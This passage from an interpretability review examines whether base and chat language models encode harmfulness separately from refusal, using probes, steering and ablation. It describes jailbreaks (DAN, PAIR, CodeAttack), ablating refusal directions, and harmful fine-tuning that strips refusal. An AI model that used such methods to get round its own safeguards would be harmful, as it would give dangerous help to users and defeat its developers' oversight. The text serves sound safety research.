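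An appendix to Zhou and colleagues' paper shows the same pattern within a single study. They plotted the activations with t-SNE, which arranges high-dimensional points on a flat map and tries to keep near neighbours together. In Llama 2 7B Chat, harmful and harmless prompts formed clearly separate regions after eight or nine layers. The base models' maps did not separate the prompts well, even though the classifiers did. The method can miss a small but consistent difference because it uses the whole vector to find near neighbours.

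On this reading, the two sets of results are compatible, because harmfulness is one modest source of variation among many in a base model and becomes one of the largest after safety training. Li and colleagues' data are good evidence of that growth, but they do little to show that the base model cannot tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

### Probes on models that only look like base models

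Several papers that seem to add to this evidence used models that had already been through post-training. *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (2025) reports probe accuracy for "baseline" models, but these are Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 1.1 7B IT (instruction-tuned) and Qwen2 7B Instruct, and "baseline" means only that the researchers had not modified them. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) trained a separate probe for each of 55 categories of harm and found high accuracy across layers, but it also used instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2 7B Instruct.

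The meaning of "base" can change even within one paper. Zhang and colleagues probed a true base model, but another experiment in the same paper has rows named "Mistral-base", "Alpaca-base" and "Vicuna-base". In those names, "base" refers to the standard version of preference training, and all three starting models were already instruction-tuned.

*Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (2026) provides less certain evidence. It describes a linear safety probe on the final layer of Pythia 2.8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The lack of an "Instruct" or "Chat" suffix suggests these are pretrained models, but they may have been trained further before the probe was applied. The words that the probe's direction points to are still of some interest.

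### Why predicting text would teach the distinction

A model can lower its pretraining loss by representing any feature of a text that changes which words are likely to follow, even though the loss contains no term for harm. Harmful subjects greatly change which words are likely. A forum question about building a pipe bomb is likely to attract warnings, jokes about the police or a notice from a moderator, while a question about joining two pipes attracts advice on sealant. A model that cannot distinguish the two questions will predict the replies to both badly.

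The size of the benefit is easy to work out with invented numbers. Suppose that 1 thread in 100 concerns something harmful, and that the first reply opens with a warning in 20% of those threads and in 1% of the rest. A model that cannot tell the threads apart does best by predicting a warning everywhere with the overall probability:

$$0.01\times 0.20 + 0.99\times 0.01 = 0.0119$$

On harmful threads, its average surprise about whether a warning comes next, measured in bits, is

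$$0.2\log_2\frac{1}{0.0119} + 0.8\log_2\frac{1}{0.9881} \approx 1.29$$

A model that recognizes the harmful threads predicts 20% there, and its average surprise is

$$0.2\log_2\frac{1}{0.2} + 0.8\log_2\frac{1}{0.8} \approx 0.72$$

Recognizing harm therefore reduces the prediction loss by about 0.57 bits at this one point in each harmful thread. It also helps the model predict later words, such as legal terms, the names of weapons or the language of crime reports. These reductions add up over a web-sized body of text, and training adjusts the weights to achieve them.

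This explains why a model would encode the distinction at all. The output step of a language model suggests why the encoding would be linear. Each word $w$ has a fixed vector $e_w$, and leaving aside a final rescaling, the model gives the word a probability proportional to $\exp(e_w\cdot h)$, where $h$ is the last layer's activation. If an earlier part of the network adds a vector $v$ to the activation, then

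$$p(w\mid h+v)\ \propto\ \exp(e_w\cdot h)\,\exp(e_w\cdot v)$$

Adding a single direction $v$ makes every word whose vector points in roughly the same direction more likely, and a linear probe can find that direction. This argument applies most directly to the last layer. Earlier layers have less reason to represent information linearly, although the layers after them also read the residual stream through dot products.

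Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, trained a linear probe to detect toxic language from the activations of GPT-2 medium, a small pretrained model from OpenAI. They trained it on 90% of 561,808 online comments labelled as toxic or not, using last-layer activations averaged over each comment. It classified the remaining comments with 94% accuracy. They then searched the network's weights for vectors that the feed-forward layers add to the residual stream and that point in nearly the same direction as the probe. Several of these raised the probability of insults and obscenities. One promoted "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", and another promoted "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward".

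Lee and colleagues also tested whether GPT-2 uses the probe's direction. On 1,199 prompts known to draw out extremely toxic text, the model's continuations had an average toxicity score of 0.453. Subtracting the direction from the last layer lowered the score to 0.245, while perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 21.7 to 23.6. The direction therefore affects which words this base model predicts.

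Toxic comments differ from harmful requests, since a request for a nerve gas recipe can be polite and a rude message may not ask for anything. Lee and colleagues' result therefore makes the prediction account plausible for harmful requests but does not demonstrate it. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) provides some support for the role of exposure. In its pretraining runs of the open model OLMo 1B, models trained on larger shares of toxic text were steadily better at detecting toxicity.

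The words associated with the probes' directions loosely fit the account. When Tsatsos passed the harmful-minus-harmless direction of base Qwen2.5 14B through the model's output step, the top words included "anonymous", "rape" and "contraception". In Qwen2.5 32B they included "dispose". These words relate to the subjects of unsafe prompts, which a text predictor has reason to track. No refusal words such as "sorry" or "cannot" appeared. The probe direction for Pythia 2.8B in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* promoted insults, "Warning", "WARRANT" and the fragment "illeg", along with apparent noise such as "Processor". In Llama 3.1 8B and the mathematics model the top entries were unreadable word fragments, and Tsatsos does not rely on this part of his analysis in his conclusions.

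## Whether a probe reads harmfulness or only wording and topic

Zhang and colleagues' probe sorted prompts almost perfectly on base Llama 3 8B, but this shows that the model represents harmfulness only if several other conditions hold. The probe must have learned more than the labels of its training prompts. The two groups of prompts must differ in harm, not in topic, phrasing or length. The probe must also work on harmless prompts with alarming words and on harmful prompts without them. If "represents" means more than "contains", the model must also use the information when it writes.

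### Memorized labels and control tasks

Write $x_i$ for the activation of training prompt $i$ and $y_i$ for its label, +1 for harmful and −1 for harmless. A linear probe reproduces every label exactly if its weights $w$ and offset $b$ solve

$$w\cdot x_i + b = y_i,\qquad i = 1,\dots,n$$

Activations in Llama 3 8B have 4,096 entries, so the probe has 4,097 unknowns. In each round of their five-fold test, Zhang and colleagues trained it on 480 prompts, which gives only 480 equations. If the prompts are in general position, meaning here that no equation follows from the others, a flat boundary can produce all $2^{480}$ (roughly $10^{144}$) possible labellings. Even with 8,194 prompts, twice the number of unknowns, a flat boundary could still produce half of all labellings. High accuracy on the training prompts is therefore no evidence about the model.

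Memorization can't explain the success of Zhang and colleagues' probe, because it did far better on held-out prompts than a probe trained on random labels would. A probe trained on random labels gets new prompts right about half the time, and on a test set of 120 prompts its accuracy would fall between about 41% and 59% in 95% of cases.

A probe can still succeed on new inputs by memorizing something that recurs in them, such as particular words. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposed a way to measure this. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an older language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same wherever the word appeared, and trained new probes to predict these tags. A probe can learn this control task only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag.

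| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Difference (selectivity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes were equally accurate on the real tags, but the neural network could have reached most of its accuracy by memorizing words. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

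*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs. When the inputs are whole prompts, the task can detect reliance on wording or topic only if the labels are assigned to something that many prompts share. If each prompt gets its own random label and no prompt appears twice, every probe will score about 50% on held-out prompts, including one that relies entirely on wording. Zhou and colleagues' arbitrary labels were a control of this kind, which can still reveal a flaw in the test, such as duplicated prompts.

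*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) offers a better template. Its probes predict whether transplanting an activation from a written chain of reasoning lets the model recover the right answer. Activations from earlier positions in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. To test for this, one control gives all activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels outperformed those trained on the shuffled labels in all 50 cases, with an average AUC difference of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

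For harmful prompts, the confound is the dataset rather than position. Every AdvBench prompt is labelled harmful and every Alpaca prompt harmless, so shuffling labels within each dataset changes nothing. The control probe would be identical to the real one, and selectivity would be zero. No analysis of these two datasets alone can show whether a probe detects harm or only detects which dataset a prompt came from.

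Some researchers doubt that selectivity, the gap between a probe's accuracy on real tags and on random ones, measures the probe's quality. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that fixed random tags create an unnatural task, which a pure memorizer solves best. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the model scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it look like the least selective probe, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. Control tasks are therefore more useful for ruling out a named confound, such as dataset or topic, than for ranking probes.

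### How far word counts get

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes for malicious prompts do anything that word counts can't. They used seven collections of malicious prompts, including AdvBench, and four of benign ones, including Alpaca. For each pair of malicious and benign collections, they trained a support vector machine on the final layer's activation at the last token. Its accuracy on held-out prompts from the same two collections was above 98%. They then replaced the activations with counts of words and short word sequences, and used naive Bayes, a simple classifier that compares how often each word or sequence occurs in the two classes. Its accuracy was between 84% and 100%, and above 95% for most pairs.

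The probes in this comparison used instruct models, but the word-count result involves no language model, so it applies equally to a probe on a base model with the same kind of training and test prompts. It shows that high accuracy on such prompts is no evidence that a probe detects more than words, though it doesn't prove that the probe relies on them. Wang and colleagues also found that activations after the first layer gave 94% to 98% accuracy, which suggests that vocabulary and phrasing are enough for high accuracy.

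Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested how accurately a classifier could identify which of 18 datasets a prompt came from. The roughly 105,000 prompts included harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections (instructions hidden in data that a model processes) and ordinary text. The classifier's accuracy was 89% using raw activations from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 96.6% using sparse autoencoder features. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only benign ones, so a prompt's source determines its label in those eleven.

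### Testing on unfamiliar datasets

A probe that has learned the peculiarities of its training datasets should do worse on others. Wang and colleagues trained probes on Alpaca and BeaverTailsEval, a set of malicious prompts, and tested them on AdvBench. The experiment included pretrained base models.

| Model | Base, training datasets | Base, AdvBench | Instruct, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.2% | 33.1% | 34.2% |
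| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.6% | 46.7% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.6% | 45.7% | 43.4% |

Wang and colleagues write that the instruct models do marginally better on the new data, but their figures show this only for Gemma. In the other two families, the base model does slightly better.

The fall from 99% to below 50% looks like total failure, but the measure exaggerates it. Every AdvBench prompt is malicious, so accuracy here is simply the share of prompts that score above the probe's fixed threshold. If a new dataset shifts all the scores downwards, many prompts can fall below the threshold even though they still score higher than harmless ones. Suppose that harmless prompts average −2 on the probe's scale and new harmful prompts average −0.2, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group and a threshold of 0. The probe then flags only 42% of the harmful prompts, but its AUC is

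$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{-0.2-(-2)}{\sqrt 2}\right)\approx 0.90$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve.

Tsatsos observed this kind of shift in base models. He set a threshold on probe scores that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, but it caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts. The probes still ranked those toxic prompts above OR-Bench's harmless ones more often than chance.

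A shifted threshold can't explain why, for some instruct models, Wang and colleagues' probes flagged harmless prompts more often than harmful ones. A probe on Gemma 3 27B, trained on Alpaca and ForbiddenQuestions, flagged about 10% of prompts from Dolly, a benign collection, but 1.2% of AdvBench and none of HarmBench, which are both malicious collections. One possible reason is grammar. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while many Alpaca and AdvBench prompts are commands, so a probe that learned to treat commands as harmless would also label AdvBench's commands harmless. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

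Fomin avoided the threshold problem by reporting AUC. He trained on all datasets but one, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the AUC fell substantially, from 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation to 0.912, but stayed far above chance, so the probe had also learned something that carries over between datasets. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) reports AUCs above 0.9 on held-out evaluations of harmful intent, but early layers already reached about 0.9, so wording may again account for much of the probe's performance.

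David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tried to improve this transfer on 13 benchmarks, again leaving out the dataset under test. They added a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to classify it, and read the activation at the end of the instruction. This raised the AUC by up to about 4 points on average, and from 81 to 91 for Llama 3.1 8B on HarmBench. The labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign", so attack vocabulary in the instruction did not cause the gain. David and Fomin do not claim that the probe reads harmfulness. Their method relies on the model responding to instructions, so the improvement may not carry over to base models.

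### When alarming words and harm come apart

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each malicious prompt with harmless content while keeping its grammar and length, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes that had classified the original prompts almost perfectly labeled 63% to 92% of the harmless versions as malicious. Accuracy rose again when GPT-4o reworded the harmless versions to change their sentence patterns. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on AdvBench, the probe's accuracy was 99.5% on the original prompts, 20.6% on the harmless versions, and 96.0% on the reworded versions.

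These probes had clearly learned sentence patterns, but those patterns were enough to separate their training data, because malicious prompts had one style and benign prompts another. A probe trained on both "make a bomb" and "make a bread" might have found a different direction in the same activations. Wang and colleagues also asked the instruct models whether prompts were safe, and the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time. They take this as proof that the models understand harm even though the probes don't capture it. But they asked about the original datasets, not the matched prompts, so the models' answers could also have depended on wording. They ran the matched-prompt experiment only on instruct models.

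Tsatsos's XSTest experiment is the closest equivalent for base models. His probes reached AUCs of about 0.9, while the best text-only classifier, which used sequences of three to five characters, reached 0.728. A classifier using single words reached 0.679, and one using prompt length reached 0.508, which is chance. The probe beat the text classifier in all eight test groups for all four base models. On XSTest, the activations of pretrained models therefore contain information about harm that simple text statistics don't capture.

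The advantage over text was mostly smaller on OR-Bench, and the probes raised many false alarms there at their default threshold:

| Base model | Toxic prompts flagged | Alarming but harmless prompts flagged | Ordinary instructions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 67% | 29% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59% | 35% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70% | 42% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 81% | 29% | 0% |

The probes therefore respond partly to harm and partly to the appearance of harm. A simple model shows how such a mixture behaves. Suppose a probe's score rises by $a$ if a prompt is harmful and by $b$ if it contains alarming words, with random variation of standard deviation 1. For $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, three comparisons give very different results:

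- Harmful prompts with alarming words against ordinary instructions: $\Phi\big((a+b)/\sqrt2\big) \approx 0.98$
- Harmful against harmless prompts, both with alarming words: $\Phi\big(a/\sqrt2\big) \approx 0.76$
- Harmful prompts in mild words against harmless prompts with alarming words: $\Phi\big((a-b)/\sqrt2\big) \approx 0.24$

The same probe looks excellent, mediocre or worse than useless depending on the prompts.

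Tsatsos's results for base Llama 3.1 8B allow a rough estimate of how much of a probe's signal reflects harmfulness rather than wording and topic. He converts AUC into the distance between the harmful and harmless groups, in standard deviations, using the formula $\sqrt2\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC})$, which assumes bell curves of equal width. On OR-Bench, whose harmless prompts also sound harmful, the AUC was 0.669, or 0.62 standard deviations. Against ordinary Alpaca instructions, the AUC was at least 0.944, or 2.25 standard deviations. At most 28% of the distance therefore remains when the harmless prompts sound harmful. The estimate covers only one model and assumes that OR-Bench's labels are correct, although they come from automated moderation and some may be wrong.

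Harmful requests in mild words are the least tested case. An example is "My neighbour is away until Sunday. What is the quietest way in through his back door?" Neither Tsatsos nor Wang and colleagues tested base models on a set of such prompts. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) covers only the reverse, harmless prompts full of biology terms, and all its models are instruction-tuned.

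### Whether the model uses what the probe finds

Even a probe that passed all these tests would not show that the model uses the distinction. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, found that probes on Qwen2.5 32B Instruct separated harmful from safe responses with AUCs of 0.965 to 0.982. In the same study, steering the activations of three smaller instruct models along probe-derived directions barely changed the average success rate of one jailbreak, which was 40.9% with steering and 41.1% without.

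The contrast is suggestive, but the probes and the steering involved different models. The steering may also have been too weak or applied in the wrong place, since another steering method lowered the success rate to 30.8%. A failed intervention is therefore only weak evidence that a model doesn't use a feature.

### A minimum test for a base model

Tsatsos's experiment already has several of the necessary parts, with true pretrained models, held-out prompt types, a text-only baseline and a second source of prompts. The most important addition is a set of prompts that varies harm and wording separately:

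| | Alarming words | Mild words |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | "How can I kill a person?" | "My neighbour is away until Sunday. What is the quietest way in through his back door?" |
| Harmless | "How can I kill a Python process?" | "My neighbour is away until Sunday. What is the best way to water his plants?" |

Each writer should contribute equally to all four combinations of harmful or harmless content and mild or alarming wording. Topics, lengths and sentence forms should also match across the four, so that none of these features reveals the label. A text-only classifier should then score close to chance on held-out topics. If it doesn't, the prompts still contain a clue that the researchers need to remove. The decisive test compares harmful prompts in mild words with harmless prompts in alarming ones, because a probe that reads only wording would score the harmless prompts higher. With 200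 matched pairs, a probe that guesses would rank the harmful prompt higher in 43% to 57% of pairs about 95% of the time, so a result well above that range is unlikely to be due to guessing.

Researchers should hold out whole topics and sources from probe training, and report AUC alongside accuracy at a fixed threshold. They should also train a control probe on labels shuffled within each topic, which is possible here because every topic contains both harmful and harmless prompts. Running the same test on a randomly initialized copy of the network would separate what the model learned in pretraining from information about the input that any network with that architecture preserves.

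The last step is to remove the probe's direction from the base model's activations and measure how well the model still predicts real text that follows harmful requests, such as warnings and moderators' replies. This is a better measure than refusal, because a base model may seldom refuse even with the direction intact. If removing the direction hurts these predictions much more than removing random directions does, and barely affects predictions after harmless requests with the same alarming words, then the model uses a representation of harm and not just of wording.

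## Harmfulness and refusal as two separate representations

A model can represent that a request is harmful without having an internal signal for refusing it. Several experiments suggest that chat models represent harmfulness and refusal as different directions, and that training or a change of language can weaken one while barely affecting the other. If so, a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests in a base model may have nothing to do with refusal.

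### Reading activations at two token positions

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) give the most direct evidence that the two representations are separate, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They studied Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen2 7B Instruct, which are all chat models, so their results don't directly show what happens in pretraining.

Zhao and colleagues recorded activations at the last token of the request and at the last of the special tokens that the chat template adds after it. They became interested in the difference because deleting the closing template tokens made the models refuse fewer AdvBench requests:

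| Model | Refusal rate with closing tokens | Refusal rate without them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 100.0% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 96.0% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 98.0% | 81.3% |

To learn what each position encodes, they needed prompts on which harm and refusal disagree. They collected harmful requests that the models answered and harmless ones that the models refused, such as "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?" They then compared each prompt's activation $h$ with the average for refused harmful requests and the average for accepted harmless ones:

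$$s(h) = \cos(h,\ \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h,\ \mu_{\text{accepted harmless}})$$

At the last token of the request, harmful requests that the model answered had a positive average score and harmless requests that it refused had a negative one, so the activations grouped by harm. At the last template token the signs reversed, and the activations grouped by whether the model refused. In Llama 2 this reversal appeared only in later layers. The researchers also checked neighbouring positions, but the activations grouped by harm in all three models only at the last token of the request.

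### Steering the judgment or the response

Zhao and colleagues computed a difference in means at each position:

$$v_{\text{harm}} = \mu^{\text{request}}_{\text{harmful}} - \mu^{\text{request}}_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad v_{\text{refuse}} = \mu^{\text{template}}_{\text{refused}} - \mu^{\text{template}}_{\text{accepted}}$$

The harmful prompts used for both vectors were mainly AdvBench and JailbreakBench requests that the models refused. The two directions therefore differ mostly in where the researchers measured them. Their average cosine similarity in Llama 2 was about 0.1, which is low but higher than expected for random vectors.

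Adding either direction to harmless requests produced refusals. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction reached a refusal rate of 94% at layer 9, and the refusal direction reached 100% at layer 11. In the other two models, the harmfulness direction was much less effective than the refusal direction. Both directions in Llama 3 would therefore count as refusal directions under the usual addition test.

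Zhao and colleagues designed a reply inversion task to separate harmfulness from refusal. After each request they appended a question, such as "Could this user prompt cause harm?", and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request the correct answer is "No", which is also a typical refusal word. An intervention that makes the request seem harmful to the model should change the answer to "Certainly", while one that moves the model towards refusing should leave it at "No".

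The results matched this prediction. In Qwen2, adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests moved answers towards "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. The effect depended on the type of harm. On requests involving hate, harassment or violence, subtracting the harmfulness direction derived from that same category produced "No" 100% of the time at the best layer, compared with 32% for a direction derived from political campaigning and 52% for the average over all categories.

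The experiment applied the two vectors to different tokens, which is a weakness. Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction to every input token, including the closing template tokens, because it had almost no effect when added to the earlier tokens alone. That weak effect supports their conclusion, since adding the harmfulness direction to the same tokens was enough to change the answer. But the refusal direction was measured at the end of the template, and it may have little effect on earlier tokens simply because the network doesn't normally use it there.

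Every version of the question also paired "Certainly" with harm, so a direction that only made "Certainly" more likely would give the same result. That explanation is unlikely for Llama 3, where the same direction made the model refuse plain requests.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, avoided the problem of unequal positions by measuring two directions at the same template token of OLMo 3 7B Instruct. One separated refused from answered requests, and the other separated approving from disapproving moral judgments. Their cosine was 0.10, which shows no detectable alignment, because activations at this token vary along only about 15 effective dimensions and unrelated directions can reach cosines of about 0.41 by chance. Removing the refusal direction cut the refusal rate from 25% to 0%, while the model's moral-judgment score hardly changed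 (0.73 against 0.75). Moral judgment is broader than judgment of harm, but the experiment supports the claim that refusal can disappear while an evaluation of the request remains.

### Separation depends on the layer

Zhao and colleagues' cosine of 0.1 is an average that can hide large differences between layers. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the two-position measurement in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with 300 AdvBench requests and 300 harmless ones. The cosine between the two directions peaked near layer 12 and fell in the late layers, and by layer 27 the directions were nearly perpendicular.

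The peak is close to layers 9 and 11, where Zhao and colleagues' directions produced the most refusals in Llama 3. The models are different, but the comparison suggests that harmfulness and refusal may be hardest to separate at the depths where interventions have the most effect. One explanation, which neither study tested, is that the middle layers turn information about harm into a tendency to refuse, so intervening on either direction there affects the response.

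Jailbreaks also change the two signals independently at layer 27, so a single variable could not explain their effects. Chua and colleagues found that DAN, which assigns the model a persona, left harmfulness high but suppressed refusal. PAIR, which rewrites the request, lowered harmfulness but left refusal high. CodeAttack, which hides the request in code, lowered both.

### Evidence from other languages

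Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, tested the distinction between harmfulness and refusal in Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and Indian languages. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many specialized subnetworks. The test used 100 malicious requests, each paired with a similar benign one, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam.

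The harm axis was the difference in means between malicious and benign prompts. A second direction was computed from refused and answered generations, at the position of the model's verdict. The absolute cosine between the two was at most 0.10 at every layer. At layer 11, the harm axis was similar across languages, with cosines of about 0.95 between pairs of Indian languages and 0.90 between English and an Indian language. The model therefore represents harm in much the same way in all six languages, although its refusals are less reliable outside English.

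Adding the harm axis at layer 10 during every step of generation made the model refuse 65% of the malicious requests it had otherwise answered, compared with about 13% for a random vector of the same length. It also made the model refuse 4% of benign requests. Adding the axis in a single pass raised the probability of refusal words for only a couple of layers, and the effect disappeared before the output. Harm information seems to influence refusal gradually, as the model writes its reasoning and answer.

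The direction computed from refused and answered generations separated the two well but did not reliably cause refusals when added. If a refusal direction is defined by the effects of interventions, the harm axis is therefore the better one in this model. The difference between refused and answered outputs may mostly reflect late consequences of the decision whether to refuse. The generation results cover only one reasoning model, and Kompella and Mahajan caution that the near-orthogonality may not hold in models without a written reasoning trace.

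*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) studied a wider set of 23 languages in Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, Gemma 2 9B IT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in ten high-resource languages, such as English and Chinese, but only 43.9% in six low-resource ones, such as Swahili and Khmer. A direction computed from the high-resource languages still separated harmful from harmless prompts in most other languages, with an AUC above 0.85. But harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower along this direction and needed a stronger push before the models refused.

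Aziz and colleagues call this a harmfulness direction, but they measured it at the final token, where Zhao and colleagues found refusal represented. Removing it also cut refusal in high-resource languages to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models. Their results could therefore come from a single direction with a fixed threshold that low-resource prompts often don't reach. Harm stays decodable in their experiments when refusal fails, but this is weaker evidence for two separate directions than Kompella and Mahajan's.

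A threshold doesn't explain every failure either. Aziz and colleagues built a classifier to detect harmful prompts and added the direction to the ones it flagged. Of the harmful prompts that Qwen still didn't refuse, 67.8% had the direction added. For Gemma the figure was 6.3%, and most of the remaining failures were classifier errors.

### When fine-tuning removes refusal

Fine-tuning on harmful examples can also separate the two, because it can remove refusal without removing information about harm. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, a study of code safety, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the instruct versions of Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, each on 300 harmful instructions paired with responses that complied. Afterwards, attacks using a set of harmful cybersecurity requests succeeded 97% to 98% of the time.

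The researchers trained logistic-regression probes on the final prompt token, using five-fold cross-validation on 300 harmful and 300 benign cybersecurity requests from one benchmark. In the late layers of all three models, the AUC stayed above 0.97 after fine-tuning, and the curves nearly overlapped with those from before.

Because Tian and colleagues trained a new probe for every checkpoint, their experiment shows only that information about harm remained linearly decodable, as they acknowledge. It does not show that the original representation or mechanism survived. If fine-tuning moved the harm signal to a perpendicular direction without weakening it, a new probe would find that direction and reach the same AUC, while any part of the network that relied on the old direction would lose its input. Applying the original model's probe to the fine-tuned model without retraining would test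 whether the direction itself persisted.

In a related experiment, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 harmful examples. The models began to accept harmful requests, but the harmfulness score at the last request token hardly changed. A fine-tuned model that had stopped refusing also retained a direction that produces refusal. They took the difference between harmful and harmless requests at the last template token, after the model had started accepting both, and adding that direction to harmless requests still caused high refusal rates.

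### Refusals of different kinds

Refusal may not have a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* computed a direction for each of 11 categories of prompts in Gemma 2 9B IT, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen 7B Chat. The categories cover unsafe requests, requests beyond the model's abilities, requests too vague to answer, and harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. Each direction came from 32 prompts that called for refusal and 32 benign ones.

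In Gemma, the directions for two different categories typically had a cosine of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. Sampling noise cannot explain this, since directions computed from different samples of the same category had average cosines above 0.95. Topic might explain it, because the categories differ in what the prompts ask about as well as in why a model should decline them.

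Adding any of the directions increased refusal of both harmful and harmless prompts, and the trade-off between the two was similar across directions. At the main strength in Gemma, each direction made the model refuse at least 92% of the prompts it should refuse and at least 93% of the benign ones. The directions differed more in how the model worded its refusals than in how often it refused. A direction from requests that treat the model as a person made it mention being an AI, and one from incomplete requests made it say that it didn't understand.

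Removing these directions gave less uniform results. On a pool of prompts from all categories, removing a single-category direction stopped at most 14.1% of Gemma's refusals, while removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories stopped 81.1%. The study also broke activations into sparse features and found a core shared by many categories alongside features specific to a few. A "refusal direction" thus depends on the prompts used to compute it. Comparisons across training need identical prompts, because otherwise a low cosine similarity between the base and trained models' directions could reflect the change of prompts rather than training.

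### What a base model's difference in means may capture

These results come from models that learned to refuse, and a base model complicates the usual recipe further. Suppose harm shifts activations by $D$ along a unit vector $u$, and a refused prompt shifts them by $R$ along a perpendicular unit vector $v$. If the model refuses a share $p$ of harmful requests and a share $q$ of harmless ones, the difference in means between the two sets is

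$$r = D\,u + (p-q)\,R\,v$$

If $D = 4$ and $R = 6$, a trained model with $p = 0.98$ and $q = 0.02$ has $r = 4u + 5.76v$, which has a cosine of 0.82 with the refusal vector. A base model with $p = 0.05$ and $q = 0.02$ has $r = 4u + 0.18v$, which has a cosine of 0.04 with the refusal vector. The same method finds mostly refusal in the trained model and almost only harmfulness in the base model. As in the earlier two-dimensional example, the base model may have a refusal vector despite the low cosine, but one that the prompts rarely activate.

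Reblitz-Richardson's measurements on base OLMo 3 7B are consistent with this. He applied the recipe used on the trained model to the base model and called the result a "proto-refusal" direction. The direction was stable, with a split-half reliability of 0.99, but its cosine with the trained refusal direction was only 0.155, about twice the matched chance level of 0.070. The cosine stayed between 0.139 and 0.155 across 13 late pretraining checkpoints. He concludes that post-training largely built the trained direction. The recipe could also explain some of the gap, since the base model's direction could be stable because it consistently captures harm. The low cosine alone cannot show which explanation is right.

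### How to tell the two apart

One remedy is to compare prompts that differ in response but not in harm. Let $HR$ and $HA$ be harmful requests that the model refuses and answers, and $BR$ and $BA$ the corresponding benign requests. A refusal direction that gives both kinds of request equal weight is

$$r_{\text{refuse}} = \tfrac12\left[(\mu_{HR}-\mu_{HA}) + (\mu_{BR}-\mu_{BA})\right]$$

The harm component cancels if refused and answered prompts are equally harmful within each pair, so researchers should match them for severity and topic. This takes many prompts in a base model. If the model refuses 5% of harmful requests and 2% of benign ones, collecting 32 refused prompts of each kind takes about 640 harmful requests and 1,600 benign ones.

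Chua and colleagues' method needs fewer prompts. They gave the same harmful request a refusing continuation and a compliant one, averaged the activations over the first 32 response tokens of each, and subtracted the compliant average from the refusing one, which exactly cancels the harm in the request. The comparison has to use response tokens because the prompt's activations are the same whichever continuation follows. But the two continuations still differ in harmful content, so a base-model version should add refused and answered versions of harmless requests. It should also vary the wording of the refusals, or the direction may capture only phrases like "I'm sorry".

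The resulting candidates then need a causal test. Reply inversion works better with a second question that swaps the meaning of the answers. For a push added to a harmless request, the two kinds of direction predict:

| Direction added | Plain request | "Could this cause harm?" | "Is this request harmless?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | Refusal only if the model links harm to refusal | "Certainly" | "No" |
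| Refusal | Refusal | "No" | "No" |

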